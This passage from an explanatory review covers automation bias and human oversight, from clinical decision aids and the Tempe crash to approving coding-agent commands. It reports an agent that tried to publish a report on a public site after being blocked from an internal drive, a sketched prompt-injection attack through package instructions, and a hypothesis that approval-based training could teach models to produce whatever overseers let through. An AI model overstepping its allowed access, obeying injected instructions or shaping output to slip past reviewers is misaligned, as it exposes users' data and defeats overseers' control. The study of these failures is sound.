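These numbers show that experience protects people only partly, but they are a poor guide to how often such errors would occur in a clinic. The "AI" was simulated, it was wrong far more often than a real product would be, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. The numbers also compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so the gap includes any help the correct suggestions gave. The problem is not limited to advice from machines. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

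There is less evidence on omission. Ten breast-screening readers in the British health service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so Sánchez treats it only as a signal. The result is still worrying because an unmarked region, unlike wrong advice, gives a reader nothing to disagree with and no reason to stop.

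### Evidence or a recommendation

Operators recover worse from an automation failure when the automation has been choosing actions as well as analysing the situation, according to the meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. Whether the automation chooses actions may also affect how well operators catch bad advice while it is still working. For example, a radiologist can inspect a marked spot in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis may mean working through the whole case again.

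The medical trials fit this idea. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, doctors found a precancerous growth in 54.8% of patients when software pointed out possible growths during the examination, and in 40.4% without it. By contrast, in a study by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on complex written cases and physicians with conventional resources scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

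Sánchez proposes that the difference lies in how much effort checking takes, but acknowledges that no trial has tested this. A later trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), used the same cases and scoring method as Goh's, but instructed the model to compare its own assessment with the physician's, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise both. Physicians who worked with the model scored 82% or 85%, depending on whether they or the model went first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The model still offered full diagnoses, so it seems a recommendation can help if the machine also shows the person where the two disagree, although even these physicians did not outscore the AI alone.

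Designers often explain a recommendation in the hope that people will notice when it is wrong. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* found no significant average effect of explanations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A controller can check "this turn keeps the aircraft five miles from the third one" by looking at the radar. Checking a list of the forty factors the software weighed would take longer than checking the traffic itself.

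People may also need time and feedback to learn to use explanations well. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included an experimental condition in which participants saw the correct answer after each case. When people received explanations without this feedback, the human and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they received both, there was a possible gain (g = 0.30, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48). None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it makes sense that people cannot learn which explanations to distrust if they never find out which answers were wrong.

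It may help even more to let people question the machine. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed how 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while conversing with one of two older language models. People alone got 55.5% right. Working with GPT-4o, which scored 71% by itself, raised their performance by an estimated 24 percentage points. Working with a much weaker model, which scored 39% by itself, raised it by 16 points. People improved even on questions that the AI could not answer alone.

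For comparison, Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an experiment in which people received fixed advice with an explanation and could not reply. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. The two experiments used different tasks and participants, so conversation may not be the only reason the results differed.

On this evidence, the safest choice is to show operators something they can check quickly, such as a marked region, a measurement or a predicted path. A recommendation is easier to justify if checking it takes less work than producing it, or if operators regularly learn whether past recommendations were right. Neither choice protects against operators missing what the system doesn't flag, since a mark also draws attention away from everything unmarked.

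### Before or after the person's own judgement

A simple precaution against automation bias is to hide the machine's advice until the person has recorded a judgement. The person can then compare the advice with their own judgement, and the advice cannot act as an anchor, a starting point that people adjust too little.

Several experiments with non-experts favour having people judge before they see the advice when that advice is wrong. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge the guilt of three defendants from witness statements. A fictitious AI assessed two cases correctly and contradicted the evidence in the third. People judged less accurately when they saw the wrong assessment before giving their own view. Agudo and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments, in which people predicted whether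 defendants would miss a court date or identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. In both, people did better when they judged first.

The clearest recent evidence for having people judge before they see a recommendation comes from trainee teachers in China. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave trainees classroom scenarios and asked them to choose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Eighty trainees judged before seeing an AI recommendation, and 80 saw the recommendation first. Half of the recommendations were deliberately misleading. When the recommendation was misleading, the odds of choosing the right plan and reason were 1.9 times higher in the group that judged first. For example, if the group that saw the recommendation first had been right 50% of the time, the group that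 judged first would have been right about 66% of the time.

When the recommendation was correct, judging first made no statistically significant difference. But the estimate leaned towards worse results, with an odds ratio of 0.82 and an interval from 0.60 to 1.13, so the experiment does not show that judging first is harmless.

### When judging first did not help

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested the same precaution with an aid that became steadily less reliable. Forty-eight physicians, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The instructions gave the aid's accuracy as 96%. Half saw the aid's answer before they heard each recording. The other half listened first, gave an answer and a confidence rating,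 and then saw the aid's answer and could change their own.

The experiment had four blocks of ten recordings. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as a clue that something was badly wrong.

| Block | Aid's answers correct | Physicians' final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81.45% |
| 2 | 60% | More than the aid, fewer than physicians unaided |
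| 3 | 50% | More than the aid, fewer than physicians unaided |
| 4 | 0% | 58.33%, also fewer than unaided |

Physicians using the aid were less accurate than the aid alone when it was good, but more accurate when it was bad. From the second block on, they would have done better without it. The unaided figures come from the first answers of the group that judged first. Those answers did not become significantly less accurate during the experiment, so it is unlikely that the recordings simply became harder, or that the mismatched displays alone caused the drop in the last block.

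After the experiment, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned without being asked that the aid had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said it had.

Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, the physicians who had judged first were right in 52.08% of cases, compared with 64.58% for those who had seen the advice first. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, that gap on its own could be due to chance, so it is not enough to conclude that judging first did harm.

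The last block helps explain why it failed. There were only two possible answers and the advice was always wrong, so it contradicted every correct first answer and agreed with every wrong one. A physician who switched to the advised answer could only go from right to wrong. Recording a first answer made the conflict visible, but the physician still had to decide whether to trust that answer or the advice.

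Many of the physicians apparently believed the aid. In the group that judged first, confidence in the first answers fell over the blocks, although the accuracy of those answers did not. Confidence also fell earlier than trust in the aid did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the machine. As they describe the trials, the physicians received no feedback showing whether they or the aid was right.

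The trainee teachers were better placed to resist the advice because they could reread the scenario, find the detail missing from the advice and compare it with the reason they had already chosen. People can replay a heart sound, but it contains no argument to compare with the machine's answer. This could plausibly explain why the results differed, though nobody has tested it directly.

People's confidence in their own skill probably matters too. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Unlike the physicians in the heart-sound study, these specialists rarely changed their first answer when the AI's was different. Judging first made them less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. It took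 no more time than seeing the AI's findings first. Since the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, seeing its findings first improved their accuracy slightly, and would have improved it more if they had not also followed its errors.

Other results are also mixed. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did about equally well overall whether they saw the AI's assessment before or after making their own, but those who saw it first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 people, in which none of three ways of making people think before accepting a recommendation reduced bias. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* reports that showing advice only on request did not improve overall accuracy. People asked for advice when they were unsure, and then followed it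 more often than people who saw it automatically, even when it was wrong.

Asking for the person's judgement first gives that judgement more weight. This makes sense when people are at least as accurate as the machine and can check the evidence themselves, but less sense when the machine is clearly better. With language models, the software should withhold the person's answer until the model has assessed the case. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the physicians who judged first pasted the case and their answer into the conversation. The researchers had instructed the model to assess the case independently, but found signs that the physician's answer influenced it.

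Recording first judgements also helps a hospital notice that an aid has deteriorated, even if it does not improve individual decisions. Suppose physicians alone are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent of the aid's. They would disagree in 26% of cases with an aid that is 90% accurate, in 44% with one that is 60% accurate, and in 80% with one that is always wrong. A computer that counted disagreements across a department could detect the change long before most of the physicians did. Disagreement does not show which side has changed, so someone would then have to check a sample of cases against the correct answers.

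### Where to set the alert threshold

Many decision aids give no advice until a score passes a threshold and then raise an alert. How many of the alerts are real depends on three quantities: prevalence, which is the share of cases with a real problem; sensitivity, which is the share of real problems that trigger an alert; and specificity, which is the share of harmless cases that do not. In a formula:

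share of alerts that are real = prevalence × sensitivity / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

Take 10,000 patients, 1% of whom have a dangerous infection, and an aid with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It flags 90 of the 100 infected patients. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 others, which is 495 people. Only 90 of the 585 alerts are real, or about 15%, although the aid sounds very accurate. The same aid looks quite different with other prevalences:

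| Prevalence | Alerts per 10,000 patients | Real alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,350 | 900 | 67% |
| 1% | 585 | 90 | 15% |
| 0.1% | about 509 | 9 | 2% |

A nurse who answers these alerts at 1% prevalence finds nothing wrong about 85 times in 100. Ten alerts in a row will all be false nearly one time in five. Each check takes time from other patients, and dismissing an alert nearly always turns out well, which encourages the nurse to keep dismissing them. The nurse is right to believe that any given alert is probably false, but the danger is that the nurse will dismiss the real ones too. A programmer who has to approve every command from a software agent is in a similar position, because almost all the commands are harmless.

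Only ten of the 9,415 patients without an alert are infected, so the absence of an alert lowers the probability of infection from one in 100 to about one in 940. Strictly speaking, that makes it evidence that a patient is not infected, although Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, argues that clinicians must not treat it as evidence that a disease is absent. If the staff stop looking for infections in these patients, nobody will find the remaining ten, which is automation bias in the form of omission.

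A real example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had a sensitivity of 33%, meaning it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and a specificity of 83%. About 88% of its alerts were false, as Sánchez reports. These figures imply that roughly one stay in fifteen involved sepsis, so the condition was far from rare, but the specificity was low enough that most alerts were still false. Staff who saw alerts one patient at a time could not have worked out these error rates.

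However, people do not always learn to dismiss unreliable warnings. Agudo and colleagues cite figures for RisCanvi, a program that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Only 18% of the prisoners it classifies as high-risk reoffend, yet officials overrule just 3.2% of all its assessments, though they may overrule the high-risk ones more often. An official may wait years to learn whether an assessment was right, whereas a nurse sees within hours that an alert was false. The program also does not display its own accuracy.

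Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real problems. For example, a stricter setting of the infection aid with 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity would raise 169 alerts, of which 70 (41%) would be real. If staff follow up every alert, the original setting finds more infections, 90 instead of 70. But if they follow up 90% of the real alerts under the strict setting and only 60% under the original one, the strict setting finds 63 infections and the original finds 54. With follow-up under the strict setting at 90%, the original setting finds fewer infections once staff follow up fewer than 70% of its real alerts.

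Designers need to measure how staff respond to alerts at each setting. They can also narrow the group that the aid monitors. If doctors can pick out a group of patients in which 10% are infected, two thirds of the alerts will be real without any change to the software. Patients outside that group will need some other check.

### How to show uncertainty

The same arithmetic can make a confidence figure misleading. A figure is calibrated if about 80% of the cases marked "80% likely" are real. Suppose the developers tested the infection aid on equal numbers of infected and healthy patients. In that test, about 95% of the alerts would have been real, so they might label each alert "95% likely". On a ward where 1% of patients are infected, the correct figure would be 15%. Designers should calibrate the display on the cases operators will see, and check it again when the mix of cases changes.

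With an accurate figure, designers can also avoid choosing between a strict and a sensitive threshold. The infection aid could mark the 169 strongest alerts as urgent and put the other 416 on a list to check later in the shift. About 41% of the urgent alerts would be real, compared with only 5% of those on the list. Staff would have a reason to respond quickly to the urgent alerts, and they might still find the 20 infections on the list. This works only if those infections can wait until the list is checked.

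Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that, in experiments, showing the AI's confidence had no significant average effect on how well people and AI did together. People may not know how to use a number such as 70%, particularly if they cannot tell whether their own judgement is better than that. Greengrass warns that a confidence display may simply reassure people unless it also shows missing data or the limits of the evidence. For example, adding "no blood test since yesterday" to "80% likely" lets a doctor see what to do next.

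A single figure for overall accuracy can do harm. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment had read that their aid was 96% accurate. If Schlicker and colleagues are right, the physicians still had that figure in mind as the aid got worse. A display of the aid's accuracy in recent confirmed cases would have contradicted it. Such a display requires prompt confirmation of the diagnosis, which is easier for infections than for slow-growing cancers.

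Designers can also slow people down when they are likely to trust the machine too much. In an experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users whose trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation before they could decide. This reduced over-reliance and made their final decisions more accurate. Showing the message "AI is thinking" for ten seconds to users with low trust did not make them more willing to accept good advice. A doctor reading a scan can easily wait ten seconds, but the same pause could use up all the time a pilot has to avoid another aircraft.

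## Supervising a machine that acts on its own

In supervisory control, the operator makes many of the important decisions in advance, by setting the machine's goals and limits. After that, the operator mostly watches, and supervision usually goes wrong during this stage.

### Goals, limits and plays

The National Academies distinguish ways of instructing a machine by how much detail the operator must supply. The operator can program every step, state only a goal, or call a "play", a template of behaviour known to work for a particular goal. Suppose an operator with four drones calls a play for searching a valley. In this play, the drones divide the area, fly parallel tracks and report anything warm. The operator adds that two must stay below 100 metres, and the drones work out the rest.

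Programming a drone takes a lot of work, and giving it only a goal leaves plenty of room for misunderstanding. A play takes less work than a program, but the operator still knows roughly what it involves and can tell when a drone departs from it. In experiments reviewed by the National Academies, plays reduced workload even in situations they weren't designed for. Their effect on situation awareness is less clear. An operator who delegates larger tasks has less reason to check the steps within each one, and may be slower to notice when something has gone wrong.

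People who use software agents set limits in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, users of the company's Claude models can set each type of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". A user might let the agent read a calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation. A long task can involve dozens of actions, and users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval requests. The coding tool Claude Code therefore also has a Plan Mode, in which the agent lists the steps it will take and the user edits or approves the whole plan before work starts.

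When an agent asks to run one command, the user can see exactly what will happen but little about why. A plan is easier to compare with what the user wanted, but it doesn't specify the exact commands. Someone who approves a plan to "delete the old test data" has confirmed the aim, but not that the agent will pick the right database. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Plan approval is safer when combined with a hard limit, such as a password that only opens the test database.

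### Why people fall out of the loop

The classic argument that people make poor monitors comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She drew on vigilance studies, which had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the display, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

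In 1987 an airliner crashed on take-off at Detroit, killing all but one of the people on board. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe how the crew had not set the wing flaps and slats correctly. They relied on an automatic warning to alert them to the error, but it did not sound.

Bainbridge's second argument is that the operator has been given an impossible task, even if they never get tired. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person, taking more factors into account. The operator therefore cannot check those decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why anyone should trust it to judge the results.

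That claim is too strong for tasks like air traffic control, where checking a turn is easier than choosing one. The argument works better for a chemical process that has to follow a complicated path over several hours, where an operator who doesn't know what the temperature should be at a given moment can't tell that the current one is wrong.

Automation can also hide the evidence of a developing fault, because a controller that keeps correcting for the fault holds everything steady until it can correct no further. Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific that gradually lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated with the rudder, so the pilots did not notice until it could no longer compensate, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before they recovered it. Bainbridge proposed having the automation report unusual corrections and designing it to fail obviously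 instead of gracefully.

Good displays and alert people may still not be enough, because watching someone else decide is a different mental activity from deciding. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested this with a car-navigation task and an expert system, a program that makes recommendations from stored rules. They compared five arrangements:

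- People made the decisions without help.
- The system recommended and people decided.
- The system acted if people consented.
- The system acted unless people vetoed.
- The system acted and people had no say.

The expert system then failed, and participants had to carry on without it. Those who had relied on it took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand all along, and the delay was greatest after full automation. Situation awareness also fell. People knew the basic facts about as well but understood less of what the facts meant. Inattention is a poor explanation, because people who had stopped looking would have missed the facts too. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing of information.

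In a later experiment, Kaber and Endsley had 30 students eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen, using ten ways of dividing the work between student and computer. Three times in a trial, the automation failed and the student had to work by hand for a minute. Students got through the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer carried it out. But Endsley and Kaber reported in their fuller account, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), that students recovered worse from a failure when the computer had been carrying out the task. Students were more aware of the situation when the computer did the selecting, perhaps because they had more time to look around, but being able to describe the situation evidently did not mean they were ready to act in it.

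Outside the laboratory, people often stop monitoring because they have something else to do. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, reviews an analysis of 143 incidents reported by aviation staff between 1986 and 1992. The most common error in situation awareness was failure to monitor, most often because of distraction by another task. In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami were trying to work out why a landing-gear light had not come on. None of them noticed that the autopilot had stopped holding altitude, and the aircraft flew into the ground.

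Giving operators fewer tasks would help, but organisations usually buy automation so that people can do other work. The National Academies call the result the multitasking effect, in which automation both allows and encourages people to turn their attention elsewhere.

Some of this is reasonable, because a machine that fails once a year doesn't need constant watching, and an operator who checks it only occasionally may be using time well. We can't judge whether this is complacency without knowing how reliable the machine is and how much harm a missed failure would do. Personality also plays a part. In a study of 40 students that Gawron describes, those whose questionnaire answers suggested a tendency to complacency were worse at spotting failures in an automated system. Selecting people who are better at monitoring might help a little, but it would not remove the half-hour limit.

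### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A division of the ride-hailing company Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an experimental driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

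| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards a phone that is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The system detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could be expected to see her |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would stop the car before it reached her |
| 1.2 | The system recognises that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for one second |
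| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and starts to plan a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer left |

The system never identified the woman as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path.

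Uber's engineers added the one-second pause to avoid hard braking for false alarms and to give the operator time to take control. If preventing the crash after that second still required harder braking than the system allowed, the system would not brake hard just to soften the impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, its factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

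The alert came nearly two seconds too late for full braking to stop the car before it hit the woman, so the system depended on the operator noticing the danger without prompting. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see her and react, which was probably enough.

This operator was inattentive, and had been for most of the trip. The operator looked down for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, and glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. The longest glance of the trip lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the same stretch of road during the previous lap, without incident. The operator had already completed the route 73 times in automated mode.

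The NTSB gave the operator's distraction by the phone as the probable cause and called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Streaming a television show was arguably plain misconduct that research on vigilance neither explains nor excuses, but Uber had also chosen to rely on a person doing a dull job perfectly, and had then removed most of the checks on that person. Until the autumn before the crash, each car had carried two people, one watching the road and the other recording events on a laptop. Uber merged the two jobs, which allowed it to run more cars.

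A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. In the eleven months to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, usually after somebody had reported them, so the count cannot show how common phone use was among the 254 operators in Tempe. When Uber resumed testing, it put a second person back in the car and monitored operators' attention in real time. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second pause, so avoiding a crash depended less often on a person's attention alone.

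Drivers of ordinary cars now do similar work without a supervisor or three weeks of training. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) discusses cars that steer and control their own speed but require constant supervision. It cites interviews with 103 Tesla users, some of whom found it easy to get around the check that their hands were on the wheel. In another study it cites, 26 professional safety drivers stayed ready more usefully, by braking or steering early where they expected trouble and by telling each other about the system's weak spots. Intervening early keeps a driver thinking ahead, but it can hide faults from the manufacturer, which never finds out what the car would have done.

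### How many machines can one person supervise?

Companies save little by automating a car or a drone if each one still needs its own operator. Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can handle from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to deal with it:

number of machines = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

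If a machine can run for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, one person can supervise 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6 machines. The operator spends two minutes on the first machine, then has ten minutes for the other five before the first needs help again. The "+ 1" is the machine the operator is currently dealing with.

Six machines at two minutes each take up the whole 12-minute cycle, so the operator has no slack. The schedule works only if the machines need help exactly in turn. If the timing is random, two will sometimes need help at once, and one will have to wait. The next table estimates the waits with a standard queueing model that keeps the averages of 10 and 2 minutes but lets both times vary randomly.

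| Machines | Share of time the operator is busy | Calls that have to wait | Average wait over all calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 17% | 20 seconds |
| 3 | 47% | 32% | 45 seconds |
| 4 | 60% | 47% | 1 minute 18 seconds |
| 6 | 81% | 72% | 2 minutes 51 seconds |

With six machines, the operator is still free about a fifth of the time, but only because several machines are sometimes stopped in the queue and others are running normally. Whether a wait of nearly three minutes is acceptable depends on what the machine can do in the meantime. A warehouse robot can stop and wait, but a drone low on fuel may not be able to. For a machine that can't wait, the number from the formula is far too high.

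Interaction time must also include the time an operator needs to understand the situation. If an operator who has been busy with five other machines needs an extra minute to understand the sixth, interaction time rises to three minutes and the formula gives about four machines. The National Academies list managing several AI systems, which may have different degrees of automation, as a research gap. They want studies to account for the mental effort of keeping track of them all.

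Remote support for driverless taxis involves far more vehicles per person. Waymo, which runs the largest such service in the United States, told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per assistant, though not every car is on the road at once. According to the formula, one assistant can support that many cars only if each needs attention for less than about 1.4 minutes an hour.

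One remote assistant can support several driverless cars because assistants do not monitor the cars. A car that is unsure about something, such as whether a lane is closed, sends a question and remains responsible for its own driving while it waits. Assistants therefore don't have to watch continuously for problems, but many cars can still ask for help at once. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars asked for confirmation at about the same time. The company later said that the surge had delayed its answers, and stationary cars added to the congestion. The formula for how many machines one person can supervise assumes that each machine needs help independently of the others, which is not true when the same event affects them all.

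### Approving what a software agent does

Coding agents call for their operators' attention with approval prompts, which let the user accept or refuse a command before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) contains the most detailed data so far on how well this works. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for Anthropic and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command.

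Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The check is a classifier, a separate program that reviews each action and tries to block those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent that could not upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and the check stopped it. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user for approval. The user, who is the weaker reviewer, then has to oversee the most troublesome sessions, but may be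 more alert after seeing few prompts that day than after seeing fifty.

Judging by Anthropic's figures, requiring both a person and the classifier to approve every command would stop few more commands than the classifier alone. Together they would have stopped 943 of 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 of the 116 that the classifier missed. If their errors had been independent, testers would have caught about 16 of those 116. Apparently the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to recognise.

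Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product while announcing it, which is a reason for some caution. The testers were also working on code that was not theirs, so they had less to lose than developers whose own files are at risk. Each tester saw just one planted command, and the figures cover only obviously dangerous commands.

The most important omission is the classifier's false-alarm rate. A check that blocked every command would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones but been useless. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, found that about 10% of its sessions included a block, but that figure does not show how many blocks were mistakes.

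Evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment, though it is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different things.

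In ordinary use, people reject 3% of requests to run a single command and 39% of plans. The 39% shows that people read plans and have opinions about them, so a question asked at that point is more likely to get a considered answer. The two rates don't measure how well people spot danger, because most single commands are harmless and deserve approval, and people may reject a plan because it solves the wrong problem or uses a method they don't want. Nobody planted a dangerous step in the plans to test whether users would notice it.

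Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) points out that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from another company, Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the check switched on. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and describes an attack that might still work because each step would look like routine setup. A software package could come with instructions to download some "model files" before running its tests, using a tool that really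 steals the user's data.

Willison prefers to run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could do harm. Setting limits beforehand is the oldest part of the supervisor's job, and it does not depend on a person or a classifier recognising an attack. But an agent without access to anything valuable can do less useful work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

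### From approving to watching

Some users have moved away from approving each step. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code let it run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking every action to watching for when the agent goes wrong.

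This could be the better way to supervise, because users focus their attention where they expect trouble, but the figures do not show that these users catch more dangerous actions. An agent that runs without approvals does more in each turn, so there is more to interrupt, and people often interrupt to add information or change their minds. People who found the tool hard to control may also have stopped using it before they became experienced. Agents reduce how much users must supervise by stopping to ask questions. Anthropic found that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more.

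*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, argues that real-time oversight becomes impractical when agents work at superhuman speed and hand tasks to further agents. An emergency stop may come too late, and some actions can't be undone. The paper also notes that close oversight is expensive and removes much of the benefit of having an agent that works by itself.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that the way companies design agents erodes oversight. The user has to pursue a goal, follow long, fast-moving records of what the agent is doing, judge each request as an expert would and foresee the consequences, all with an interface built mainly to keep the agent running. Under that load, people take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

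Mitchell and colleagues add a mechanism that Bainbridge could not have foreseen. Developers often train models on people's approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward agents for confident summaries and simplified plans, which make the next user less likely to look closely. In time, a model could learn to produce whatever its overseers will let through. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it in a deployed agent.

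The evidence for the rest of Mitchell and colleagues' case is uneven. Anthropic's testers got worse over 50 prompts within a session, which fits the claim about fatigue, but a break might reverse that decline, so it doesn't show a lasting loss of skill. For lasting effects, Mitchell and colleagues rely on developers' own accounts and on studies of other kinds of AI use, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. They reject the reply that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a person using a search engine judges the pages it returns, whereas a person supervising an agent has to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. That difference is real, but few experiments have tested whether practice helps people authorise actions well.

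Mitchell and colleagues' practical proposals do not depend on settling this. Agents could finish a logical unit of work before presenting the changes, so that the user reviews related actions together. Employers could rotate reviewers, enforce breaks and ensure that whoever approves the work does not benefit from approving it. They also suggest that software could track whether people spend less time on each review while still approving just as much, but warn that employers might use such records to judge staff.

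They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches, much as Anthropic did with its testers. A company that did this regularly would know its reviewers' miss rate instead of guessing it. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers about each planted error immediately afterwards should avoid most of that problem, since they could distinguish the tests from the agent's own mistakes.

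## What the operator must understand about the machine

Anyone who supervises a machine or weighs its advice needs to know five things: what it is doing, why, what it will do next, how certain its output is, and under what conditions it stops working. Suppose air traffic software turns an airliner ten degrees to the left. The controller can see the turn on the radar, but not whether the software is avoiding another aircraft or a storm. The radar also doesn't show when the software will turn the airliner back, how certain its prediction of a conflict is, or whether it can handle an aircraft that has stopped reporting its position.

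A person weighing advice mostly needs to know why the machine recommends something and how confident it is, because they must judge whether that particular recommendation is good. An operator who may have to take over needs more to know what the machine is doing now and what it will do next, because they will have to finish what it started. A controller who takes back two flights must know at once that one is halfway through a turn, but can learn why later. Both the person weighing advice and the operator need to know under what conditions the machine stops working, so that they can discount its advice or be ready to step in.

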